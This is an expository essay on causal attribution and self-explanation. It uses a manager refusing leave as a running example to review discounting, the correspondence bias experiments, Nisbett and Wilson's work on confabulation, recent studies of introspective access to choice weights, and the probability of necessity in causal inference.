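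Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, derive both patterns from one model. A museum visitor puts money in a donation jar, and an observer wants to know how generous she is. If *a* is the probability that she donates, *s* the pressure of the situation and *d* her generosity, then

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*.

Generosity is measured here in standard deviations from the average. If nothing pushes the visitor either way, her donation should raise the observer's estimate of her generosity from 0 to 0.39. If the jar is missing and she leaves money anyway, the estimate should rise to 0.75. If an attendant has just told her that the museum may close without her help, it should rise only to 0.08. It still rises slightly because a few people would have refused even then.

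### How much to discount

Psychologists used to disagree about whether people discount too much or too little, partly because they had no standard for the right amount. In 1995, Michael Morris and Richard Larrick proposed one based on probability theory. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) lists the four things that determine the right amount under this standard: how likely each cause was beforehand, how reliably each produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many causes there are.

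Suppose the manager is worried enough about staffing to refuse a request for leave on 50% of afternoons, and hungry enough to refuse one on 30%. The two are independent, and nothing else makes her refuse. In 100 afternoons with one request each, she is worried on 50, hungry on 30, and both on 15, so she refuses on 65 (50 + 30 − 15). She was worried on 50 of those 65, so an observer who learns only that she refused should raise the probability of the staffing motive from 0.5 to 50/65, or about 0.77.

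Then the observer learns that she was hungry. That leaves 30 afternoons, and she refused on all of them. She was worried on 15 of the 30, so the probability of worry returns to 0.50, its value before she refused. The refusal was evidence of worry only because something had to explain it, and her hunger is enough to explain it.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Each row changes only what it mentions.

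| Assumption | Belief in staffing motive after the refusal | After learning of her hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Either cause is enough, and they are independent | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| She refuses only if both are present | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hunger is commoner on short-staffed days (staffing worry has probability 0.8 when she is hungry) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Hunger is commoner on well-staffed days (probability 0.3 when she is hungry) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
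| Hunger alone makes her refuse only half the time | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Hunger is rare (5% of afternoons) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| A grudge, present 20% of the time, would also be enough | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If she refuses only when she is both worried and hungry, her refusal already shows that she was both, so learning of her hunger adds nothing. If she tends to miss lunch because she is covering for absent staff, her hunger is also a sign of a staffing problem, which largely offsets the drop in belief that she was worried.

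Learning of a rare alternative cause should reduce belief in the first cause more than learning of a common one. If the manager were hungry nine afternoons in ten, she would refuse nearly every request, so a refusal would raise belief in a staffing worry only to 0.53. Learning that she was hungry would then lower that belief only slightly.

The grudge matters more if the observer learns that she was not hungry. If hunger and worry about staffing were the only possible causes, the observer could then be certain that she was worried about staffing. With a grudge as a third possible cause, the probability that she was worried about staffing is only 0.83.

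Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the original probability *explaining away* and reserve *discounting* for a fall below it. Most writers use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction helps identify mistakes. An observer whose belief in a staffing worry falls below 0.5 is treating hunger as evidence against that worry. This inference is right in the fourth row, where the two tend not to occur together, but wrong in the first.

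An employee who knows only that the manager refused and was hungry cannot tell which row applies, and the right answer could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.00. He might find out how often she misses lunch in short-staffed weeks. But to learn whether hunger alone would be enough to make her refuse, he would have to see how she responds when she is hungry and the rota is full. Kelley thought that people rely on *causal schemata*, general impressions from experience of how causes combine. Two colleagues with different impressions of the manager could therefore hear the same two facts, reason correctly, and disagree about her motive.

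### The essay experiment

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested what people conclude when they know someone had little choice about what to say. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some readers saw an exam question that told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, some saw one that told the writer to criticise it, and the rest saw one that let the writer choose. The readers estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The table gives their average estimates.

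| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The two figures in the bottom row differ by 21 points, but they should be about the same if the exam question fully explained which side the writer took. Readers did discount, since the gap was 42 points when the writer had a choice. Popular accounts sometimes miss this. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?*, for example, says the results were the same with and without a choice.

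Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had overlooked the instruction or not believed it. In a second experiment, with 97 students, the essay was the opening speech for a college debate. Readers of an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood that he had little choice. Yet they thought him much more favourable to Castro than a debater assigned an anti-Castro speech (41.3 compared with 23.7). The result was much the same when readers first had to write a speech on an assigned side.

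A third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners again inferred his real views from a speech even when his side had been assigned. On a scale from 15 to 105, where higher scores mean more opposition to segregation, they rated a speaker from New Jersey who argued against segregation at 90.1 if he had chosen his side and 89.5 if he had not. When he argued for segregation, they rated him at 37.7 if he had chosen his side and 59.7 if he had not. Listeners expected a northern student to oppose segregation, so they learned little about his views from a speech against it, whether or not he had chosen to give it. A speech in favour surprised them, and their judgment then depended on whether he had been instructed to give it.

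The debate experiment also shows augmentation. Some readers saw a speech that gave both sides of the argument. They rated the debater's sympathy for Castro at about 40 if he had been told to attack Castro, compared with 33 if he had been told to defend him. The same speech suggested more sympathy when the debater had to resist an instruction to attack Castro in order to give both sides. But readers could have given the instructions more weight. They still saw a debater who only half followed an instruction to defend Castro as more favourable to him than one who obeyed an instruction to attack him.

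### Bias or reasonable inference

Psychologists call this tendency to infer people's attitudes and character from their behaviour, even when the situation constrained it, the *correspondence bias*. In 1977 Lee Ross explained it by what he called the fundamental attribution error, in which people underestimate the influence of situations on behaviour and overestimate that of lasting dispositions. Jones later favoured another explanation, that readers start from what the essay says and then adjust too little for the instruction. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, adds that people's guesses about how common an attitude is may also help sustain the effect.

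Walker and colleagues reply that inferring a writer's views from an assigned essay is an error only if the writer could not have refused the instruction. In 1980, when a researcher told university students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% did so. If strong opponents of Castro sometimes refuse to defend him, a student who does defend him is less likely to be a strong opponent. Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study and also asked readers for estimates, such as the probability that an opponent of Castro would write a pro-Castro essay when told to. On average, the readers expected about 85% of students to comply, and their conclusions were consistent with their estimates.

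This reply justifies some inference, but only a small one if 85% of students comply. Suppose that 20 students in 100 support Castro, all 100 have to defend him, and 85 do. Even if the 85 include all 20 supporters, only 24% of them support him. If the students instead have to attack him and 85 comply, including all 80 opponents, the other five are supporters, or 6%. The side an assigned essay takes can therefore change the probability that its writer supports Castro by at most 18 percentage points, however many supporters there are. On Jones and Harris's scale, which spans 60 points, the equivalent limit is about 11 points, but their readers' estimates for the two sides differed by 21.

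The side of the essay alone would justify a 21-point gap only if readers expected about a quarter of students not to comply. Roughly that share did not comply in the 1980 study, but such an expectation is hard to reconcile with the debate readers' view that the writer had very little choice. The wording of the essay may explain some of the difference. As Jones and Harris point out, the instruction fixed the side but not the arguments, and a writer who already believed in a cause might find it easier to argue for. The inference was probably partly reasonable, and it is unclear how much of the rest was a mistake.

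The averages also don't show how much readers disagreed. In the first experiment, estimates of the writer's attitude had a variance of 148 for the assigned pro-Castro essay, compared with 18 or less for the other essays. Some readers took the assigned essay almost at face value, while others largely dismissed it because of the exam question. People who know exactly what the situation was can still disagree widely about how much it explains.

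People sometimes make the opposite inference. In a 1982 experiment, readers who knew the writer's attitude had to judge how much pressure he was under, and they inferred pressure even though his attitude could explain the essay. Someone who only underestimates situations should not do this. Walker and colleagues' model predicts both results because it assumes that neither an attitude nor an instruction makes the essay certain, so knowing about one does not rule out the other.

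### Stopping at one cause

In the worked example, the observer did not know whether one possible cause, the manager's worry about staffing, was present. Often an observer knows that two causes were present and wants to know whether each contributed. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1978) noted that Kelley's theory was about whether causes known to be present had contributed, while participants in the experiments he cited had been asked whether a cause was present.

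In one study, 165 people received descriptions of 24 everyday events. In one description, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. Some participants learned only that someone close to her had recently died of cancer. Others also learned that she often gives to charity. A third group learned that the death definitely contributed to her donation, and had to judge whether her charitable habits did too.

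Across 48 comparisons, simply mentioning a second possible cause changed the average probability that the first had contributed by less than 0.01. But when participants learned that one cause had contributed, they gave the other a lower probability in 44 of the 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. A separate group judged whether a cause had been present at all, and knowing that another cause was present did lower their estimates, by 0.09 on average.

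It is reasonable to discount one cause somewhat when another is known to have contributed, but the mere presence of a second cause should usually lower belief in the first as well. Suppose that a staff shortage leads the manager to refuse six times in ten, that hunger does so four times in ten, and that they work independently. If she refuses and only the shortage was present, it must have contributed. If she was also hungry, the probability that the shortage contributed falls to 0.79, because hunger alone might have caused the refusal. If the observer learns that hunger did contribute, the probability falls to 0.60. Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants discounted one cause only when they knew that another had contributed.

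Shaklee and Fischhoff suggest that people look for a cause that is enough to explain an event and, once they find one, ignore or dismiss the others. They call this the *principle of minimal causation*. People seem to use it more as a shortcut than as a considered view. In a further experiment, 53 people who were told to be as accurate as possible made both kinds of judgement about the same events. They lowered their estimate 38% of the time, raised it 33% of the time and left it unchanged 29% of the time, so the average hardly changed.

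The way researchers ask the question can also make people appear to choose a single cause. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a review by John McClure, who found that many studies had used one scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other. On such a scale, rating the manager's temper as more important means rating the rota as less important. Many discounting effects disappeared when researchers used separate scales.

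The shortcut leads to mistakes when causes combine. Suppose that the manager refuses 80% of requests when she is both worried about staffing and hungry, 10% when she is only one of these, and 5% when she is neither. Using the earlier figures for how often each occurs, a refusal makes it 83% likely that she was worried about staffing. Learning that she was hungry should *raise* this to 89%, since hunger alone seldom makes her refuse. An observer who treats the missed lunch as the whole explanation will instead become less confident that she was worried about staffing. An employee who makes this mistake will see that he could ask again after lunch, but will overlook the option of finding someone to cover for him, which would probably work even if she were hungry.

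Sometimes the strength of an action shows whether one cause is enough. If $25 is a small sum for Susan, either her habit or her loss could explain the gift, and with both she might have given more. Shaklee and Fischhoff note that discounting makes sense in this case. If $25 is a large sum for her, it may have taken both. Hunger might explain a brief "no", but perhaps not a "no" followed by ten minutes on how understaffed the team is.

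Stopping early also gives too much influence to whatever the observer hears first. If a colleague mentions the missed lunch before anyone mentions the rota, the employee may settle on hunger and never ask about the rota. If he had heard about the rota first, he would have settled on that instead. And if the colleague was wrong and the manager had eaten at her desk, he will have accepted a false cause and missed the real one.

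## What people's own explanations are worth as evidence

The employee could ask the manager why she refused. On Anscombe's view, her answer would be the best evidence available, unless she lied. But if Nisbett and Wilson (1977) are right in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, even an honest manager may be guessing at the causes of her refusal, much as the employee is.

### Explaining by plausibility

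Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know things about themselves that observers don't, such as what they are feeling, attending to and planning to do. But they argue that when researchers ask people how something influenced a choice or judgment, people answer by judging whether that sort of thing would plausibly lead to that sort of response. People may mistake this judgment for a memory of how the influence happened. They learn most of their ideas about what is plausible from their culture, and some from noticing which things tend to occur together.

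Such explanations can be right. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies were not there. His answer is probably true, but his neighbour could have guessed it. Similarly, the manager may cite short-staffing because managers usually refuse leave for that reason. If that was also her reason, her answer is correct, but she did not reach it by introspection.

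A *confabulation* is a sincere explanation that is not based on knowledge of the cause. It can be true, so someone who explains her action correctly may not have known its cause. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed comparing people's explanations of their own responses with those of observers who have only heard the situation described. If the observers explain a response as accurately as the person who made it, that person's accuracy is not evidence of introspection.

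### Stockings, shocks and cords

In one study, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly, and most seemed to find the question strange.

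The shock study, by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter (1966), is the placebo experiment that gives Nietzsche some support. Participants received a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a placebo pill that they believed would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also common effects of a shock. Nisbett and Schachter expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. These participants took four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

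When an interviewer asked why he had taken so much electric shock, a typical participant said that he used to build radios and might have got used to it. Only three of the 12 people in the pill group said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. After hearing the theory, the others typically said that it probably applied to many people but not to them.

These interviews are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because Nisbett and Wilson first reported them 11 years later, from unpublished data. A commenter on Yvain's blog post about this research, *the limits of introspection*, asks whether the pill affected only the three people who noticed its effect. This seems unlikely, because if the other nine took as much current as the comparison group, the three would have had to average 13 times that amount to bring the whole group's average up to four times.

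Participants may have overlooked the pill because it was an implausible cause. In *Interpersonal Simulation of an Attribution Experiment*, observers asked to predict the result predicted the opposite. They expected people who took a pill with shock-like side effects to report pain after about 6 shocks, compared with 8.5 for people whose pill had unrelated side effects, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Someone who expects such a pill to make shocks harder to bear is unlikely to name it as the reason he tolerated so many.

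People can also credit something that did not help them. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most could not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Maier then casually set a cord in motion, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. He had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

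Nisbett and Wilson found mistakes in both directions in their own studies too.

| What the researchers varied | Its effect | What people said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent or answering similar questions | Doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs, and about a third accepted their influence when asked directly |
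| Whether a sad passage from a novel included a description of a baby's messy crib | None detectable | 86% of those who read the description said it increased the emotional impact |
| Whether a power saw was running outside during a film | None detectable | 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film |

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the thesis directly. Women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. Different versions varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how the details had influenced each judgment. Observers who had not read the file said how such details would influence their own judgments.

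For intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' predictions were about as inaccurate. Everyone knows that good grades, one of the five details, suggest intelligence, but fewer people know that we tend to judge someone more favourably when we expect to meet her, which was another of the details.

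### Choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people will explain choices they never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

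Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they reported afterwards. They did no better with less similar faces, and even those with unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional after a swap as after an ordinary choice. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result for shoppers' choices of jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

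Some explanations of the swapped faces mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A participant who chose a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. This can't have been his reason, so it is a clear case of confabulation. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he chose her because she smiled. These participants seem to have remembered something about their real reason.

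The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a false reason without noticing anything odd, but not that they would have been wrong about their reasons for choices they really made. The researchers had given them false information about what they chose, and it was reasonable to trust the card in their hand. If someone altered the manager's records to show that she had agreed to the leave, she might find reasons for agreeing, but her explanation of a refusal she remembers could still be accurate.

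Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described an even clearer case of confabulation in 1978. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to choose matching pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. When they asked why, he had to answer with the left half, which had not seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

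The patient gave this explanation without hesitation, and it fitted all the information available to the speaking half of his brain. But he lacked the relevant information because of the surgery. Nothing prevents what the manager noticed in the rota from reaching the part of her brain that produces speech. The patient's mistake shows that people can explain themselves fluently without knowing the cause, but it reveals little about how often they do so when the relevant information is available to them.

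### Objections to the 1977 studies

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in general. They admit choosing situations this way, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that an influence can matter without being the main cause. Someone who said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right, even if the word "ocean" helped him think of it.

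Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, had stated their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute, and had used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they do.

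That study compared averages, which can hide how much more readers know about their own reactions than observers do. Suppose the spilled coffee makes 60% of readers like the applicant slightly more and 40% like her slightly less, and every reader knows how it affected them. Observers who guess that spilled coffee makes people like her slightly more will match the readers' average report without knowing how any particular reader reacted. Each correlation also rests on only five details. If we treat these as a sample of the many details that might have influenced readers, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

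Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review selective and argued that *demand characteristics*, cues that reveal to participants what researchers expect, could explain its data. For example, a researcher who apologises for a noise and asks whether it affected someone's ratings suggests that it might have. They also objected to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access to their mental processes. The objection seems fair, since people who know why they acted will also agree with observers who guess correctly.

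Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that many studies of unconscious influence test awareness too weakly to show that it is absent. For example, researchers need to ask about the information people actually used, before they forget it. In the stocking study, people probably compared the pairs one after another and favoured the last one they examined. If so, position mattered only because it set the order, and someone who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right could have been telling the truth about how she decided. But Nisbett and Wilson do not report anyone saying that she chose the last pair she examined.

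*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the *causes* of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself, and they confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. On this view, a shopper might be fully aware of feeling each fabric and coming to prefer the last one, even if she did not know that the order had produced her preference.

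This is a good defence of introspection, but it does not make people's explanations much better evidence of causes. The manager may accurately describe opening the rota, seeing two absences and deciding that the team could not cope. But if she would have decided otherwise after lunch, her description leaves out a cause that the employee wants to know about.

### Morris and colleagues' test

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much weight they give to different considerations. Their five studies involved 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention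 to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. In the standard model, a person scores each option by multiplying the value of each attribute, *x*, by the weight she gives it, *w*, and adding the results:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

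She then chooses the option with the higher score. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores the other attributes. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen gets a total of 0.715, while one that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen gets 0.555, so she takes the larger home. If her weights were swapped, she would take the home with the better kitchen. We can infer little about her weights from one choice, but 100 choices narrow them down considerably.

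Only 40% of participants seemed to use this method. The others took shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they considered. Many earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighed attributes and added them up, which probably made people look less aware of their methods than they were. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the shortcuts and asked participants whether they had used them.

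In two further studies, 421 observers each saw all the choices of one participant from an earlier study and estimated how that person had chosen. The observers earned more for accurate answers, while the choosers had no such incentive.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
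| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who reported their whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the others' reports were nearly as accurate. People were less accurate about their overall method, and most got at least part of it wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of this variation. Questionnaires about how well people think they know themselves did not predict who was accurate.

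Morris and colleagues also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The scientists also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would report their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right. Many experts seem to have taken the older research to show that people know less about how they make decisions than they really do.

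The observers' results are hard to reconcile with the full 1977 thesis. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people are aware of an influence if they report it more accurately than observers who have only a general description of the situation. The observers here did worse than the choosers even though they saw all 100 choices, so by that test the choosers were aware of their weights.

The choosers might have had some other advantage, such as knowing from past experience that they dislike small homes. Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, but they doubt it because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other ways. Choosers may also have remembered which rows of the table they looked at, and Nisbett and Wilson always allowed that people have this kind of private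 knowledge. A chooser's report is useful to someone who wants to know what mattered to her, whether she introspected or remembered where she looked.

### How both findings can be true

A person can know how she weighs the attributes in front of her and be unaware of an influence that nobody lists. Suppose a shopper compares two items that differ in one attribute. Let *d* be how much better the right-hand item is on that attribute, *w* the weight she gives to it, and *b* a small preference for whatever is on the right. She chooses the right-hand item when

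*wd* + *b* > 0.

If the two items are identical, *d* is 0 and *b* determines the choice, even if *b* is small. The stocking study used identical pairs, so differences in quality could not hide the effect of position.

If the items differ a lot, *b* rarely matters. Suppose *w* is 10, *b* is 1, and *d* is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The preference for the right then changes her choice only when *d* is between −0.1 and 0, which is 5% of the time. Morris and colleagues made sure that the two homes differed substantially on every attribute, and they randomised which home appeared on which side, so any preference for one side would have had little effect on the weights they inferred. They did not ask participants about such a preference, so someone could have had one, been unaware of it and still scored highly for self-knowledge.

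Similarly, the manager may know that she cares more about cover than about the notice rule, but not that hunger makes her slightly more likely to refuse. When half the team is away, she refuses because of the gaps in cover and can explain her refusal well. When one person is away and she could go either way, hunger may lead her to refuse, and an explanation that mentions only the gap would then be incomplete. Her account is therefore least reliable in borderline cases, which are often the ones people most want explained.

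Hunger could also change the weights themselves without her knowing. Morris and colleagues suggest testing for this sort of ignorance by using subtle visual cues that are known to change how people choose and seeing whether participants can report the change.

It is also unclear how well results from tables of homes and films would apply to decisions in an office. The tables list what to consider, and people have no reason to hide a dislike of traffic. A manager has to notice the relevant considerations herself, and if one of them is a grudge, she may prefer not to notice it, as Kant would expect. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of biases in their social choices.

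### When to believe the agent

How much an explanation should change an observer's mind depends on how much more likely the person is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the shortage was the manager's reason. She would cite it 95% of the time if it was her reason, but still 70% of the time if it was not, because it is the obvious thing to say. After hearing her cite it, he should raise his estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

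An unexpected explanation can be much stronger evidence. Suppose he also thinks it 50% likely that she refused because she was annoyed with him. She might admit this only 10% of the time if it were true, but she would say it perhaps 0.5% of the time if it were false. If she does say it, he should be about 95% sure it is true. She could be mistaken about this too, but she wouldn't say it just because managers usually do.

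If she denies that hunger affected her, he learns very little. Nearly everyone in the stocking study denied that position had influenced them, and people it hadn't influenced would presumably have denied it too. Her confidence may not help him much either, because, as Nisbett and Wilson point out, people rarely discover mistakes of this kind. A man who blames stress for his insomnia can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a terrible week, he can say that the stress exhausted him.

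Her testimony about which considerations she weighed should count for more than his inference if she gives it soon afterwards and has little to hide. She knows whether she opened the rota and whether she had heard about the two absences. She may also know that she was worried about a client he has never heard of. The observers who did worse than the choosers had seen 100 decisions, and he has probably seen only a few of hers. After several months, her memory of that afternoon will have faded, and Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time.

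The employee's inference should count for more when people seldom notice the possible cause, such as hunger or the order in which she read the requests, and he has good evidence of its effect. Researchers could know that position influenced people's choices of stockings because they had compared many choices among identical pairs. The employee has no comparable evidence. If he knows only that she missed lunch, he is guessing that hunger affected her, which doesn't justify rejecting what she says about the rota.

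He could also check how accurate her explanations usually are. If she says she refuses leave only when she cannot find cover, he can look at how she responds when others ask with cover already arranged. If she agrees to most of these requests and refuses most of those without cover, he has some reason to believe her explanation for refusing his. If she refuses both kinds equally often, she is probably wrong about why she refuses, even if she is being honest.

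## Whether the action would have happened anyway

Suppose the employee has better evidence about the manager's hunger than anyone is likely to have. For years the office canteen has closed on random days, and the manager misses lunch whenever it does. She has refused 60% of the requests she received on those days and 40% of the rest. Hunger makes her more likely to refuse, but the employee still doesn't know whether she would have agreed to *his* request if she had eaten.

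He is asking whether her hunger was a *but-for cause* of the refusal, meaning that she would not have refused if she hadn't been hungry. She considered his request only once, while hungry, so we can't observe how she would have answered after lunch.

### What a cause does and what it did

In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish what a cause does in general from what caused a particular event. Their example is a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider that the highest dose could cause diabetes, but not the lower ones. But in the two cases chosen for closer attention, it decided that nobody could establish that Lipitor was responsible, and Pfizer won.

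Dawid and Musio list four questions that people ask about individual cases. Applied to the manager, they are:

- Forecasting: she has missed lunch, so how likely is she to refuse?
- Backcasting: she refused, so how likely is it that she had missed lunch?
- Decision: should he wait until she has eaten before he asks?
- Attribution: she missed lunch and refused, but did she refuse because she had missed lunch?

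He can use her record to forecast her answers, to decide when to ask and, if he knows how often the canteen closes, to backcast from a refusal to a missed lunch. Attribution is harder because he already knows that she missed lunch and that she refused. He needs to know whether missing lunch led her to refuse, and he can't learn that by counting hungry days and refusals.

### Choosing what to imagine

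"If she had eaten" could mean, for example, that she had a sandwich at her desk, or that she went out for an hour with a colleague who offered to cover the week. In the second case she might have agreed because of the offer, not the food. Dawid and Musio raise the same difficulty about a woman who took 80mg of Lipitor daily for three years. Someone who asks whether the drug caused her diabetes could compare what happened with what would have happened on a lower dose, a shorter course or no drug at all, and each comparison might give a different answer.

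The outcome has to be specified just as carefully. If the employee would have asked again every day until she refused, lunch could have delayed a refusal but not prevented one. When the outcome is death, a court has to ask whether the person would have died by a certain date without the drug, since everyone dies eventually.

Sometimes the obvious alternative to compare against doesn't suit the purpose of the question. Several US states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, arguing that the companies had hidden what they knew. Dawid and Musio point out that if the companies had disclosed it, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and their health care might have cost more. For the claim to make sense, it seems a court has to imagine people who were healthier but died when they actually did. Dawid and Musio think that choosing what to hold fixed is a matter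 of imagination rather than science, and depends on why someone is asking.

For the employee, the most useful alternative is that she ate a sandwich at her desk and nothing else changed before he walked in.

### The probability of necessity

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) study the *probability of necessity*, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For the manager, it is the share of her refusals while hungry that lunch would have prevented.

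She would have given each request one answer if she had been hungry and one, possibly the same, if she had eaten. The table shows three ways 100 requests could divide by these pairs of answers, and all three fit her record exactly.

| What would happen to the request | Hunger never prevents a refusal | The two answers are unrelated | Hunger always changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused whether she is hungry or fed | 40 | 24 | 0 |
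| Refused only if she is hungry | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Refused only if she is fed | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Granted whether she is hungry or fed | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| **Probability that hunger was necessary to a hungry refusal** | 20/60 = 0.33 | 36/60 = 0.60 | 60/60 = 1 |

In every column she would refuse 60 of the 100 requests when hungry and 40 when fed. The employee sees only these totals, because nobody sees how she would answer the same request under both conditions. He can therefore conclude only that the probability is between one third and 1.

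Tian and Pearl give the general formula. Let *p*₁ be the rate of the effect with the cause and *p*₀ the rate without it. The probability of necessity (PN) then satisfies

max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁).

For the manager, the lower limit is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or one third, and the upper limit is (1 − 0.4)/0.6, or 1. The formula requires that nothing affects both her answers and whether she is hungry. The random canteen closures guarantee this, but the condition would fail if she tended to miss lunch on short-staffed days. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing these limits requires further assumptions or another kind of data.

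The range can be narrower. If she refused 90% of requests when hungry and 60% when fed, the lower limit would still be one third, but the upper limit would be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. She would grant only 40 requests in 100 when fed, so lunch could have prevented at most 40 of the 90 refusals she would make when hungry.

The probability equals the lower limit only if hunger never prevents a refusal, which people often assume. However, a hungry manager might agree to a request just to end the conversation, and Muslim judges in India and Pakistan acquitted more defendants when the Ramadan fast was longer. Even if hunger prevented only ten refusals per 100 requests, lunch would have prevented 30 of the manager's 60 hungry refusals, and the probability would rise from 0.33 to 0.50.

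Courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled the risk. The formula supports this rule, since the lower limit is above one half whenever *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀. But a smaller increase does not show that the exposure was probably harmless in a particular case. Hunger makes the manager only one and a half times as likely to refuse, yet it could still have been necessary for every refusal she made while hungry.

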